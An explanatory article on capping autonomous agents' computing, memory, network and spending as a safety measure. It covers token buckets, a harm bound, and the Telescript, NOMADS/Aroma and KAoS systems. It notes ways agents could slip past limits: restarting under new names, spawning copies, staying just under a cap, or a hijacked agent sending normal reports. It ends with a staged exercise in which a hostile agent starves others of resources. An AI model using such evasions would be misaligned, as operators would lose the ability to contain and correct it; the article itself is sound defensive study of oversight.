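# Resource limits for autonomous software agents: capping computing power, memory, network traffic and rate of use as a safety measure

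## What a resource limit does that a permission does not

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for someone without asking for approval at each step. Examples include the mobile agents of the 1990s, which moved from one computer to another to do their work, and the AI agents of 2026, in which a language model runs commands, sends messages and spends money. Whoever runs an agent can restrain it with permissions, which determine what kinds of action it may take, and with resource limits, which determine how much computing power, memory, disk space, network traffic or money it may use, and how fast. Resource limits are best known as a way of sharing a machine among programs, but they also matter for safety because they limit the harm an agent can do before somebody stops it.

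In *Terraforming Cyberspace* (2001), Bradshaw, Suri and colleagues explained why NOMADS, the agent system they were building, needed its own version of the Java virtual machine (the program that runs Java code). The ordinary version could give a program permission to write only to /tmp, the directory for temporary files, but it could not limit how much the program wrote there. A program could therefore fill the disk without breaking a rule. The ordinary version also could not control how fast a program read from the network or wrote to it.

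Keeping the program inside /tmp is a form of access control, which determines whether an agent may perform a kind of action at all. Capping how much it writes there is a form of resource control, which limits how much of a permitted resource the agent may use, and how fast. Pandey, Hashii and Lal make the same distinction in *Secure Execution of Mobile Programs*, but call the second kind "consumption control".

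### Why a limit needs a memory

An access decision can consider each request separately. A Java permission names a thing and the operations allowed on it, such as reading and writing a set of files, or connecting to a set of network addresses. A program with permission to write to /tmp may write a billion bytes there as well as one. Enforcing a limit, however, requires metering, which means measuring how much of a resource each agent has already used. Some rules that grant or deny access also require metering. Pandey and colleagues imagine a database owner who decides that, once more than twenty outside programs are running on the system, each may query the database up to ten times. Applying this rule requires counting the running programs and the queries each one makes.

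The counter also has to persist after the program stops running on a host. Otherwise, a mobile agent could use up its allowance on one host, move to another, and return to the first for a fresh allowance. Pandey and colleagues therefore proposed lifetime limits, which cap a program's total use across all its executions, and noted that a host can impose them only if it can tell programs apart.

Resource limits take extra work to enforce, which partly explains why Java's designers left them out. *Java Security Architecture (JDK1.2)* (Gong, 1998) presented the permission scheme that Sun Microsystems was then adding to the language. Among future directions, it rated a limit on the number of windows a program could open as relatively easy, and a limit on memory or file system use as potentially quite hard to implement efficiently. *Policy-Directed Code Safety* explains that Java made no safety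 check when a program sent data, so a host could deny network use altogether but could not slow it down. It adds that the designers could include only a few checks, because each one took time even if the policy in force did not need it. A later proposal to the Java Community Process (JCP), through which companies extend the language, still listed a cap of 32 MB of memory per application among the things that existing Java interfaces could not express.

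Even when checks take little computation, it is not obvious when to count an agent's use against its limit. *Fence* (Li, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2015) describes a small piece of software that sits between applications and the operating system and caps everything from processor time to open sockets. Suppose a program asks to send 1 MB over the network. If Fence counted the full megabyte beforehand, it would often count too much, because the system may accept only part of the data, and the program would then wait longer than it should. If Fence counted only afterwards, a program could start many threads that each make a huge request, and monopolize the network before any of that use was counted. Fence usually holds a new request until the program has waited long enough to offset its earlier use, lets the request through, and then counts the data actually sent. A single very large request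 can still get through, followed by a long wait. Splitting large requests into small ones prevents this but can change their meaning, since three 20 kB datagrams are not the same message as one 60 kB datagram.

### Quantity limits and rate limits

A quantity limit caps total use, such as bytes written or money spent. A rate limit caps use per unit of time. The choice between them depends mainly on whether the resource becomes available again after it is used.

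Processor time and network capacity renew themselves. Idle processor time cannot be saved for later, so there is little sense in giving a program a fixed amount of it merely to protect other programs. A rate limit fits better. Li and colleagues measure the program's use over a period and pause it until the average falls below the threshold. A quantity limit fits memory, disk space and slots for open files, which do not renew themselves. A program usually keeps memory or a file slot until it releases it or ends, and what it writes to disk stays there even after it has ended. A few resources cannot be counted in this way. A particular network port is unique, so a host can only assign it to one program or another, which is close to granting a permission.

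The same resource may need more than one limit, because people care about it for more than one reason. A monthly limit on an application's mobile data limits the phone bill, but the owner also needs a per-second limit to stop the application from slowing every other program for a minute. Processor time is renewable for the machine, but a customer who pays for it by the hour does not get the money back.

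A limit also differs from a low priority. In *Fence*, Li and colleagues tested the difference by playing a high-definition film on a laptop while a second program, the "everything hog", consumed all the processor time, memory, disk and network capacity it could get. The player decoded 16.7% of the frames with the hog unrestricted, 19.2% with the hog at the lowest scheduling priority, and 21.8% with a combination of the standard tools. When Fence held the hog to 1% of the processor, 10 kB per second of disk traffic and 10 MB of memory, the player decoded 99.8%. Low priority also had no measurable effect on battery drain or heat, because a program of any priority may use whatever the others leave idle, while a cap applies even when the machine has nothing else to do.

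That test supports capping every resource together, because a program held back on one can still do damage through another. It is weaker evidence about hostile programs, because the hogs did not try to get around the limits and the design depends on somebody having already identified the program to restrain.

### Delay, refusal, termination

When an agent reaches its limit, the system can make it wait, refuse the request, or end the process. The choice matters because non-malicious agents reach limits too. Li and colleagues wrote Fence for programs they call "useful-but-gluttonous", such as a browser that has loaded one badly written page.

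Delaying a request that exceeds the limit is the gentlest response and the natural one for a renewable resource. The request goes through once enough time has passed, so a well-behaved agent loses only time, though that can matter if its task has a deadline. The waiting requests are held in a queue, and anyone who stops a misbehaving agent must also empty its queue, or the delayed actions will still go out.

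Waiting may never free up more of a non-renewable resource, so Fence returns an error. If its programmer planned for the error, a non-malicious agent keeps its work so far and can try an approach that uses less of the resource. Otherwise, it may crash or repeat the request over and over.

Ending the process is the surest response and the most disruptive. The agent loses any unsaved work, and killing a whole browser because of one page loses all the other pages too. Sometimes it is the only option. Seattle, a research network that uses Fence and runs on volunteers' laptops and phones, kills any program that tries to exceed its memory cap. Its developers found no clean way to take memory back from a running program on every operating system.

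All of these are hard limits. A soft limit only slows the agent or raises an alarm. The JCP proposal describes an application that requests a notification when its traffic passes 10 MB per second, so that it can start compressing its data. It also describes a management system that uses a soft limit to detect applications using more than 90% of processor time, so that it can terminate them in a separate step.

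### The token bucket

A rate limit of ten messages an hour should not force an agent to send exactly one every six minutes, because legitimate work comes in bursts. But a counter that resets each hour is too loose, since the agent could send ten messages at 1:59 and ten more at 2:00.

A token bucket handles both. The bucket holds at most b tokens and starts full. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r, and any that do not fit are lost. Each action uses one token. If less than one token remains, the system delays the action, refuses it, or marks it and lets it through. (These tokens are permissions to act, not the tokens of text that a language model reads and writes.) The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the example of a bucket that holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds, with a packet of data arriving every millisecond. The first five packets pass, but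 the sixth fails because the bucket then holds only two thirds of a token.

In any interval of length t, the bucket admits at most b + r × t actions, because it holds at most b tokens at the start, gains at most r × t during the interval, and loses one with each action. *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997) made this bound the test of conformity for a class of Internet traffic. Over any period, the data sent must not exceed the rate times the length of the period, plus the depth of the bucket. Because the bound applies to every period, it covers the worst three hours of the year, whenever they begin.

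A quantity limit works like a token bucket that never refills. If an agent has to satisfy two limits, whichever is lower at a given moment constrains it. *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* (Aboul-Magd) shows this for a peak rate combined with an average rate.

### A bound on harm

Now suppose that an agent goes wrong: somebody has hijacked it, or it has misunderstood its task, or it has a bug. Let h be the most harm that one action can do. Let T be the stopping time, which runs from the start of the misuse until the agent has actually halted and so includes detection, decision and shutdown. The agent can act at most b + r × T times in that period, and therefore

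harm ≤ h × (b + r × T)

If the agent also has a quantity limit Q that is lower than b + r × T, the bound is h × Q.

For example, a rate limit might let an agent send a burst of 20 messages and then 10 an hour. If an operator stops the agent three hours after it starts sending fraudulent messages, it has sent at most 20 + 10 × 3 = 50 of them. Adding a quantity limit of 40 messages caps the total at 40, whether the operator takes three hours or three days. At its maximum rate, the agent reaches that cap after two hours. A rate limit alone gives the operator time to intervene, but the total can keep growing until someone does.

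The formula can also be used to work out an agent's limit from the harm its owner can tolerate. If nobody will check the agent between Friday evening and Monday morning, about 60 hours, and the owner can accept at most 50 bad messages, then with the same burst of 20 the rate can be at most one message every two hours. Many agents that behave as intended could not do their jobs at that rate. The owner can allow a higher rate by shortening the stopping time, for instance by having someone on call at weekends.

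The number of agents weakens the bound more than any other factor. A hundred agents, each with its own bucket and no cap on the total, can send 100 × 50 = 5,000 messages in the same three hours, even if each keeps within its limit. Network engineers add limits in the same way. For a combined flow, Wroclawski sums both the rates and the depths of the separate buckets. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* adds that the full combined burst occurs only if all the senders burst at the same instant, which is less likely with unrelated traffic than with agents that run the same software on the same instructions. An aggregate limit, one ceiling shared by many agents, restores the original figure. If all hundred draw on a single bucket of 20 tokens that gains 10 an hour, they can send 50 messages between them in that time.

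### When the bound holds

Of the quantities in the formula, h is the one an operator is least likely to know. A message to one colleague and a message to a mailing list of ten thousand people each use one token. The operator can fix this by making larger actions use more tokens, as networks do when they count bytes instead of packets. A message might use one token per recipient. But if the number of tokens depends only on size, an agent can send a great many tiny requests. The Linux manual page *tc tbf* describes a token bucket in which every packet uses some minimum number of tokens, because even an empty packet occupies the link for a while. The formula also assumes that harms add up. If fifty messages together reveal a secret that no single message contains, the total harm is not fifty times h.

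Metering errors raise the bound on what a program can use. Fence cannot intercept every use of the processor, so it checks at intervals, and a program can exceed its allowance between checks. On a desktop machine, checking every 100 milliseconds added less than 4% overhead, while checking every 20 milliseconds added more than 10% for most of the higher allowances. Li and colleagues point out that the checks may also fall behind schedule when the machine is overloaded, which lets a demanding program take more than its share when processor time is scarcest. Failing to recognize an agent can be worse than mismeasuring its use. A new token bucket normally starts full, so an agent that can restart itself under a new name, or start copies of itself, gets another burst of b each time.

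The agent must therefore not control the limit, either directly or through its own identity. The component that applies the limit, called the enforcement point, has to be outside the agent's reach, as it is with Linux control groups, where the operating system meters a set of processes. It also has to be upstream of whatever it protects. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a household whose router limits one computer to 2 megabits per second while a distant sender transmits 8 megabits per second to it. The router can discard three quarters of the traffic, but the connection from the provider still carries all of it unless the sender detects the losses and slows down.

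Somebody then has to stop the agent, and a limit only weakly helps them decide when. Venners, in *Security*, doubted that a system could easily tell a hostile Java program from an honest one with a heavy workload. Wroclawski forbids routers to treat traffic above the limit as unusual or as a sign of error, because many packets normally exceed it in some parts of a network. An operator has reason to investigate when an agent reaches its cap, but needs other evidence to notice one that stays just below the cap and may be doing harm at nearly the full permitted rate.

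A rate limit cannot prevent harm when a single action can be ruinous, because any limit that lets an agent act at all allows at least one action. Pandey and colleagues recount a demonstration that Hamburg's Chaos Computer Club gave on German television. A web page installed a small program that searched the visitor's computer for Quicken, a personal finance package. If the program found Quicken, it added one transfer order to the batch waiting there, and the money left the account the next time the victim paid the bills. Any rate limit loose enough for ordinary household payments would have let that order through. Such actions should be banned, which is a limit of zero, or a person should have to approve each one beforehand. Approving a whole batch is not enough, since Quicken's user set off the payments together and did not notice the extra order.

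## Telescript: a budget carried by the agent

In the mid-1990s, the software company General Magic designed agents to work while their owners were offline, when nobody could approve the agents' actions one at a time. Its system, Telescript, ran programs that travelled between computers with different owners. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes a shopper whose handheld device sends an agent to camera shops' computers to bring back the three lowest prices. An instruction called "go" paused the agent, moved its code and data to another computer, and resumed it there at the next instruction. The device had to be connected only when the agent left and when it returned.

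Both the agent's owner and the owners of the computers it visited had reason to want limits. Wexelblat (1994), in *More crypto in real life*, reposted a message in which Luis Valente of General Magic explained that an agent with a bug could "run away" and consume resources its user would have to pay for, and that a malicious agent could harm the companies that let it in. White adds that agents usually ran unattended on servers, where a person was less likely to notice misbehaviour than on a personal computer. A misbehaving agent could therefore run for a very long time before anyone stopped it, so the limit had to work without anyone watching.

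### The permit

Every Telescript agent carried a permit, a record of what it could do and how much it could use. The agent could read its permit but not increase anything in it.

The maximum lifetime, in seconds, limited how long an agent could exist even if it did very little, so an agent whose owner had forgotten it would not stay forever. White imagines an agent that books a flight and then creates a second agent, which sleeps on the airline's computer for two weeks and checks for delays once an hour on the day of travel. A sleeping agent uses almost no processor time but still takes up space, and White suggests that the airline might charge for its "room and board".

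The maximum size, in bytes, limited the space an agent could take up. An agent took the data it owned along when it moved, so the limit also affected network traffic.

The allowance limited the total computation an agent could use in its lifetime, measured in units that General Magic called teleclicks, but nothing capped how fast the agent used them. The permit also set a priority, which only determined how the agent ranked against others waiting to run.

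The remaining entries were yes-or-no rights. *System and method for distributed computation*, a patent by White, Helgeson and Steedman that continues a 1993 application, includes "canGo" for travelling, "canCreate" for creating other agents and "canSend" for an agent to send out copies of itself. A lecture slide, *Telescript agents*, also lists "canGrant", for granting permits, and "canDeny".

The agent carried its permit, so its own allowance did not reset when it left a host and came back. Pandey and colleagues' lifetime limits were meant to address the problem of such resets. Each agent also had a name that identified its owner, and one company's computers required proof of that identity before admitting an agent from another company. Valente said that nobody could forge the identity. Wexelblat was less confident and wrote to ask him what kind of encryption General Magic used.

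A program called the engine ran the agents on each computer and enforced their permits. Valente had argued that agents were safe partly because the engine interpreted their instructions, so they could not touch the computer's memory or files directly. Readers objected. In *Valente clarifies on Telescript*, a follow-up carried on 9 February by RISKS Digest (1994), a forum on computer hazards, Valente (1994) admitted that he had worded his claim imprecisely and that an interpreted language is not safer in itself. The permit was only as reliable as the engine enforcing it, and the owner of a travelling agent had to trust the engine of every company it visited to count its resource use correctly.

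### Refusal for a missing right, destruction for an exceeded quantity

Telescript blocked any action an agent had no right to take. In the patent by White and colleagues, if an agent without "canSend" tries to send out copies of itself, the operation fails with an error called "Permit Violated". Unless the agent's programmer planned for the error, it can spread until the agent's main procedure fails, and the engine then destroys the agent.

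According to White, the engine destroyed any agent that exceeded its maximum lifetime, maximum size or allowance.

This difference makes sense for computation and time. An agent that is refused one forbidden action can still do everything else, but every instruction uses some computation, so an agent with no computation allowance left cannot do anything, including handle an error. An engine also cannot stop time from passing. The argument is weaker for size, because an engine could refuse a request for more memory and let the agent continue with what it has, as Fence does when it returns an error.

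A Telescript agent could also impose a temporary, stricter permit on itself. If it exceeded that permit, the engine notified it instead of destroying it. In White's sample code, a shopping agent limits itself to 90% of its allotted time and computation before it leaves home. If it reaches that limit, it stops shopping and uses the remaining 10% to return and report the failure. This soft limit helps an agent recover from its own bugs, but a malicious agent would not adopt it.

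### Entering another owner's computer

Telescript divided each network into regions, each made up of computers under one owner. Each region contained "places", programs that received visiting agents and offered them services, such as a shop or a directory. The agent's owner, the region and the place could each assign the agent a permit. The agent had a right only if all three granted it, and for a quantity, the lowest figure applied. When the agent moved on, the restrictions of the next place and region replaced those of the last.

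A place could check an agent's name, program and permit before deciding whether to admit it. In the message that Wexelblat reposted, Valente says the place could refuse the agent, admit it under its existing permit, or admit it under a stricter one, such as a permit for only 100 teleclicks during the visit. White and colleagues give the example of a place on a small personal computer that turns away any agent requesting more than 1,000 units of processing. They chose the number arbitrarily, but the example shows how a host could use declared budgets to reject resource-intensive agents before they had used anything.

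The same count could support billing. The host could compare the agent's permit on arrival with its permit on departure and charge the owner for what the agent had used. Billing required this metering, so a commercial host had a reason to do it.

Checking whether to admit an agent takes time and processing. To avoid a delay on slow networks, the patent's preferred design moves the agent first and checks it afterwards. An agent that no place admits goes to "purgatory", a place in every engine that never refuses entry. There, the engine can take away the agent's rights to create, send or terminate agents but leave it the right to travel, so that it can do little except leave. The preferred design also counts the processing for the entry check against the place's own permit, so a flood of unwanted agents could use up a place's allowance even if it refused them all. Limits on each agent do not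 prevent this, but White notes that a region could also control how many agents of a given kind it allowed.

### Agents that create agents

Telescript had two rules to stop an agent from escaping its limit by copying itself. An agent could give the agents it created only capabilities it had itself, and had to share its allowance with them.

In the patent, when an agent sends out copies of itself, each copy gets an allowance, and the engine deducts the total from the parent's. An agent with 1,000 teleclicks that gives 300 to each of two copies keeps 400. If the copies make further copies, they divide their own 300 in the same way. The agent and its descendants, however many there are, can together use no more than the original 1,000.

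This effectively capped the family's total use without a central counter, which would have needed a message across the network whenever an agent in the family used something. Telescript only had to do the subtraction once, when the parent made the copies. The rule was especially important because, as White and colleagues explain, a copy could travel without its parent's consent and refuse to meet it. A parent might therefore be unable to call back a faulty copy, but it had already limited how much the copy could use.

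Dividing the budget in advance also has drawbacks. The parent has to guess how much each copy will need, and one may run out while another has plenty left. AI agents that delegate work to other agents have the same problem. Dividing the budget also limits total use but not the rate of use. Ten copies running at once can use up their combined allowance up to ten times as fast as one agent, which matters if the danger is a sudden load on somebody's server. The rule also covers only agents with a common ancestor, so if a user launches ten agents separately, their combined limit is the sum of ten budgets.

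### An example trip

In a made-up example, a user gives an agent 1,000 teleclicks to compare camera prices at three shops. Before leaving home, the agent sends a copy with 200 teleclicks to each of two shops, which leaves it with 600. It restricts itself to 90% of that, or 540, and keeps 60 for the journey home. Then it goes to the third shop, where the region allows visitors 500 teleclicks and the shop allows them 300.

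The shop's limit is the lowest, so the agent can use at most 300 teleclicks there. Normally, it might use 40 to look up the price and then leave. The shop then bills the user for 40, the difference between the 300 the agent arrived with and the 260 it left with.

If a bug makes the agent look up the same price over and over, it reaches the shop's limit of 300, and under White's rule the engine destroys it. The 60 teleclicks it kept for the journey home do not help, because it never reaches its own limit of 540. White's sample agent has this weakness because it calculates its 90% before it leaves. A more careful agent would read its permit again on arrival and restrict itself to 270. If the shop and region had set no limits, the agent would have been notified at 540, with 60 teleclicks left to get home.

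The shop's limit also applies to one visit at a time. An agent could use 290 teleclicks, leave, and negotiate a new permit on its return, unless the shop recognized its name and refused. The agent's own allowance would still stop it during the third visit at the latest.

Whatever happens at the three shops, the agent and its copies cannot use more than 1,000 teleclicks between them. If a teleclick costs one cent, the user will pay at most $10 for computation.

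### The strengths and weaknesses of a fixed budget

The $10 maximum holds however long the stopping time is, even if the user does not look at the device for a month. This is the main advantage of setting the budget before the agent leaves, and it suited users who were often offline. The budget also let hosts accept programs from strangers without first working out what those programs would do.

Choosing the right limit is hard. White's sample shopping agent waits at a warehouse until a product falls to the price its customer wants. The warehouse cuts every price by 5% on the first of each month, but its customers do not know this. A customer who wants 20% off needs the agent to wait for five cuts, because four only bring the price down to about 81% of the original. If the customer gives the agent a three-month lifetime, it will fail even though it works correctly. A much longer lifetime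 would avoid this, but would also let a faulty agent stay much longer.

Large budgets are also risky for long-lived agents because an agent can use its whole budget at once. White describes an agent that has ordered a film and a pizza for its owner every Friday for months. Suppose that each Friday takes 50 teleclicks and the owner allows enough for a year, or 2,600. The agent could use them all in one night, and if one pizza order takes 10 teleclicks, it could order 260 pizzas. The permit would limit the owner's bill for computation, but its limits on lifetime, size and computation only indirectly limit what the agent charges to her credit card. To protect her properly, the permit would need to count money or orders, and preferably limit them per week.

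A fixed budget also cannot adjust to what the agent does once it is running. An agent comparing prices and one stuck in a loop are both charged in teleclicks, and a malicious agent that stays within its rights can continue until its allowance runs out. A host could impose a stricter permit when an agent arrived, but it could base that decision only on the agent's owner, its program and the allowance it requested. NOMADS later let hosts change an agent's limits while it was running.

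Destroying an agent that exceeds its budget can also cause harm. White's camera shopper carries the best prices it has found from shop to shop, so if an engine destroys it at the twentieth shop, the results from the first nineteen are lost. The problem is bigger if the agent has already bought something. In another of White's examples, an agent buys theatre tickets and then orders flowers for the same evening. If it runs out of teleclicks after buying the tickets, the purchase stands, but no flowers are ordered, and the agent no longer exists to tell the user about the tickets.

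## NOMADS and KAoS: limits changed while the agent runs

A Telescript host had to set an agent's limits when the agent arrived. NOMADS, which researchers at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida built around 2000, let a host tighten an agent's limits while the agent was running. A companion system called KAoS managed the rules about who could change a limit and when.

*Strong mobility and fine-grained resource control in NOMADS* (Suri, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2000) divides the system into Oasis, the environment in which agents ran, and Aroma, a new virtual machine that executed their Java code. Ordinary Java could not limit how much a program wrote to /tmp or revoke a right it had granted. According to *State Capture and Resource Control for Java*, also by Suri, Bradshaw and colleagues, a permission lasted as long as the process that held it. An operator who discovered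 that a program was hostile could kill it, but could not withdraw its right to use the disk and leave it running.

### What Aroma limited

Suri and colleagues list these limits:

| Resource | Rate limits | Quantity limits |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Bytecodes per millisecond, or a percentage of processor time | None listed |
| Disk | Bytes read and bytes written per millisecond | Total bytes read, total bytes written, disk space |
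| Network | Bytes read and bytes written per millisecond | Total bytes read, total bytes written |

Disk space and total bytes written need separate limits because a program can write a 1 MB file, delete it and write it again all day. It never uses more than 1 MB of disk space, but the total it has written keeps growing.

Aroma limited an agent's rate of processor use but not its total computation, the reverse of Telescript. An Aroma host could prevent a sudden load, but an agent held to 5% of the processor could keep using that 5% indefinitely.

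Aroma's operators could set the processor limit as a percentage of processor time or in bytecodes, the simple instructions that make up a Java program, per millisecond. A limit in bytecodes per millisecond lets the agent's owner predict how long a task will take. If a task needs 50 million bytecodes and the agent may execute 10,000 per millisecond, it takes five seconds on any computer that can supply that rate. But the agent would take half the processor on a computer that can execute 20,000 bytecodes per millisecond, and a tenth on one that can execute 100,000. A percentage is better for protecting the host's other programs because it leaves them the same share on any computer, but the agent's owner then needs to know the computer's speed to predict how long the task will take.

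It is unclear whether Aroma could limit memory. Suri and colleagues do not list it among the controls, and neither does the main text of *Terraforming Cyberspace*, by Bradshaw and colleagues. But a diagram in that paper includes controls on how much memory a program uses and how fast it allocates more. The most likely explanation is that the diagram shows the intended design and the text describes what worked at the time. If so, a hostile agent could have stayed within every limit on the processor, disk and network and still exhausted the host's memory.

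### Delays the agent does not see

Aroma enforced rate limits and quantity limits on disk and network use differently. If a read or write would exceed a rate limit, Aroma delayed it until the rate allowed it, without notifying the program. If a request would exceed a quantity limit, Aroma refused it and raised an exception, an error that the program can catch and handle. Fence later made the same distinction, because waiting brings a rate back under its limit but does not reduce the total already used.

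Because Aroma hid the delays, programmers did not have to change their code to run under it. A program could query the virtual machine for its limits, but if it did not, its disk or network would only seem slower than usual. The drawback is that a non-malicious agent that has not checked its limits may treat slow responses as a fault, abandon a request and resend it, which uses up more of its allowance.

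Bradshaw and colleagues give a more ordinary reason to put limits in the virtual machine. Suppose a new system has to share a network with existing ones and may use only 500 kilobits per second. With Aroma, its developers could request that limit from the virtual machine instead of building it into their own program. The limit is also more trustworthy this way, because a bug in the program cannot remove it.

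### The cost of a separate virtual machine

Suri and colleagues report that processor control added 6.6% to 6.9% overhead, while disk and network control added very little. A program uses the processor with every instruction but reads and writes only occasionally, so metering the processor takes more work.

The percentage overhead might be higher on a faster system. Aroma had no just-in-time compiler, which speeds up a program by translating its bytecodes into the computer's own instructions as it runs. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that Aroma was significantly slower as a result, so an agent moved to it in 2001 was slowed by both the missing compiler and the metering. On Aroma, a program that needs 100 seconds without processor control would need about 107 with it. If a compiler reduced the 100 seconds to 10 and the metering still took 7, the overhead would be 70%. A compiler might speed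 up the metering too, but Suri and colleagues had not yet added one, so their figure doesn't show how much the overhead would change.

J-SEAL2, another mobile-agent system of the period, rewrote an agent's bytecode before running it, adding instructions that counted the agent's use of the processor and memory. The rewritten agent could run on any standard Java virtual machine, including one with a fast compiler. However, the added instructions counted only work done by rewritten code, so they missed work done in libraries written in other languages. The counting code also ran inside the agent's own program, so the system had to prevent the agent from altering it. Aroma's meters were in the virtual machine, beneath the agent's code, but only hosts willing to install Aroma could use them.

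### Stopping an agent without destroying its work

Aroma could also save the complete state of a running program and restore it later, on the same computer or another. A program can run several sequences of instructions side by side, called threads, and the saved state included the instruction each thread had reached and the data it was working on. An outside request could trigger a save at any moment, without the agent's cooperation. Suri and colleagues had to design for threads that were waiting for something when the request arrived, since a hostile or faulty program might wait forever.

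The researchers built this mainly so that agents could move between computers and survive failures, but it also gave an operator an alternative to slowing an agent down or killing it. Telescript destroyed an agent that exceeded its budget, along with any results it was carrying. With Aroma, an operator could suspend a suspicious agent, keep its work and decide later whether to resume it. A false alarm therefore does less harm, so the operator can act sooner. Suspending an agent does not undo anything it has already sent or bought.

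### Policies and guards

Because a limit could be changed at any moment, the system also had to control who could change it. KAoS (Knowledgeable Agent-oriented System) did this through policies. In *Coalition Agents Experiment*, Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues compare KAoS policies to stop signs and highway patrol officers, which restrict how people drive but don't plan their routes. The policies were separate from the agents' code, so an administrator could change them without rewriting the agents, and they applied even to agents written without any knowledge of KAoS.

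KAoS grouped agents into domains, which could match an organization, a country or a task and could span many computers. A policy could apply to a whole domain, to every agent on one virtual machine, or to a single agent. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, an administrator entered a policy change in a graphical tool called the KAoS Policy Administration Tool (KPAT). A program called the domain manager then resolved any conflicts with existing policies, stored the new policy and notified the guards, one on each virtual machine. Each guard put the policy into effect using whatever controls its machine offered.

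Those controls depended on the virtual machine. On a standard Java virtual machine, the guard could grant permissions and revoke many of them, but it could not cap a program's disk or network use. On Aroma, it could revoke any permission and also change resource limits. A domain-wide resource policy therefore protected only the hosts that ran Aroma.

Aroma's meters recorded each program's resource use, and guards could also search those records for patterns that suggested an attack. A trusted guard could then propose a new policy without waiting for an administrator to notice them.

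### Authorizations and obligations

KAoS distinguished authorizations (what an agent may do), which Bradshaw and colleagues call permissions, from obligations (what it must do). The two can depend on each other. An agent that receives access to a shared resource may take on duties in return, and an agent that accepts a duty may receive the permissions it needs to carry it out.

Suppose an agent may use a busy network on condition that it reports its status every five minutes. The guard can enforce the authorization in advance by checking each request to use the network and refusing those that break the rules. It cannot enforce the reporting duty this way, because an agent that fails to report makes no forbidden request that the guard could refuse. The agent breaks the rule only when five minutes have passed without a report, and by then it is too late to prevent the violation.

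The guard can only watch for the breach and respond to it. It might alert an operator, start a replacement agent, or find the missing information elsewhere. It might also impose a sanction, such as a lower limit or the loss of network access, which can reduce the harm an unreliable agent does later but does not supply the report.

Bradshaw and colleagues wanted KAoS to prevent harm where possible and repair it when prevention failed. They illustrate this with a Joseph Malins poem about a town that argues over whether to put a fence at the top of a dangerous cliff or an ambulance in the valley below. KAoS could describe agents' obligations before it could do much to enforce them. In 2001 Bradshaw's team was still developing the mechanisms for obligations, and Allsopp and colleagues later listed checking that agents met their commitments as work for future demonstrations.

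### Why a monitor can enforce a cap but not a duty

Other systems share KAoS's difficulty with duties. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a rule. The monitor knows what the program has done but not what it will do. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens.

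In the narrow sense used here, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which no step can undo the violation. In symbols, let σ be a run that breaks the rule and σ[..i] its first i steps. Then there is some i such that every continuation of σ[..i] also breaks the rule.

The rule "never write more than N bytes" meets this definition because once a program has written N + 1 bytes, no later action can reduce the total. To enforce the rule, the monitor needs only a running count n of the bytes written. It allows a write of k bytes if n + k is at most N, and otherwise halts the program. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, for which the monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. Basin (2012) also gives access rules that depend on a program's history as examples of what this kind of monitor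 can enforce.

"Eventually send a report" does not meet the definition. However long the program has run without sending the report, it might still send it at the next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Halting the program would only prevent it from ever sending the report.

Halting a program can even cause the breach. Schneider mentions a rule for online shops that no customer may pay without receiving the service. Even a successful purchase may include a moment when the customer has paid and the seller has not yet delivered. Stopping the program at that moment breaks the rule permanently. A monitor that can only halt programs would therefore have to forbid the payment, even though most sellers would have delivered. The same problem affects an agent that reaches its resource limit halfway through a transaction.

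### What a deadline changes

A deadline turns the duty into a safety property. If an agent must report at least every five minutes, five minutes without a report breaks the rule, and a later report cannot undo the violation. Schneider makes this point about access to shared resources. A rule that nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum is a safety property, but a rule that nobody is denied the resource forever is not, because a person still waiting could always get it later.

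A monitor can detect with certainty that an agent has missed a deadline, but it may not be able to prevent it. Schneider notes that a monitor cannot enforce every safety property, and deadlines show one reason why. A monitor can block a program's next write, but it has no control over time, so halting a silent agent just before the deadline does not make the report arrive.

Halting the agent does guarantee that it never runs for more than five minutes without reporting. This doesn't help someone who needs the report, but it may be enough for someone worried about what an unsupervised agent might do. If an agent goes wrong in a way that stops its reports, its stopping time is at most five minutes plus the time it takes to shut it down. However, a hijacked agent may keep sending normal reports, and then the rule doesn't shorten the stopping time.

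Schneider's result also shows that a guard can lower a cap on a running agent at any time without violating the agent's other caps, because ruling out more behaviour can never break a safety property. However, a lower cap can make a duty impossible to carry out. If the guard cuts an agent's network rate almost to zero, the agent may be unable to send a required report, and another rule may then penalise it for not sending it. An operator who restricts an agent should leave it enough capacity for its duties or suspend those duties.

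### A hostile agent in Binni

The Coalition Agents Experiment (CoAX) tried these systems together in a staged military operation. Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues report in *The coalition agents experiment* that the programme ran from February 2000 to October 2002 and had 26 formal partners from Britain, the United States and Australia. Its demonstrations were set in an imaginary Africa in 2012. In the scenario, a country called Gao has annexed land and named it Binni. Agadez, a country to the south, has attacked in response, and Gao has persuaded the United Nations to send a peacekeeping force. Gao belongs to the coalition, but its partners do not trust it.

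CoAX's *Binni 2000 (9 Months) Demonstration* describes the part of the story involving resource limits. A coalition sensor platform already hosts an agent called DAO, which observes Agadez. Gao asks to put its own agent, GAO, on the same platform to observe Agadez independently. The coalition agrees, on condition that GAO joins a restricted subdomain whose agents run on Aroma.

The coalition then discovers that Gao has been supplying false intelligence. An administrator uses KPAT to stop the coalition's planning software from communicating with agents in Gao's domain. Access control suits this problem because the coalition no longer wants any information from Gao. But the GAO agent is still running on the sensor platform, and Gao retaliates by having it write continuously to the disk or network to starve the other agents of resources. The attack consists entirely of overusing access the agent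 already has.

A guard, which CoAX also calls a sentinel, monitors how much GAO uses. When GAO exceeds certain limits, the guard triggers a change in the subdomain's policy, and Aroma lowers the rate at which GAO can use resources. An operator can then use KPAT to lower it further. In another version, the guard proposes the policy change to a human administrator, who makes it. In both versions, GAO keeps running at a lower rate and DAO continues to observe Agadez.

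The accounts differ slightly on how well the defence protected the other agents. CoAX describes DAO's ability to continue observing as unimpaired, but Allsopp and colleagues reproduce a screen from the demonstration showing the other agents' processing rate falling during the attack. Both accounts could be right if the other agents slowed down at first and recovered once Aroma had lowered GAO's limits. An initial slowdown would be expected, because the guard has to detect excessive use before it can respond.

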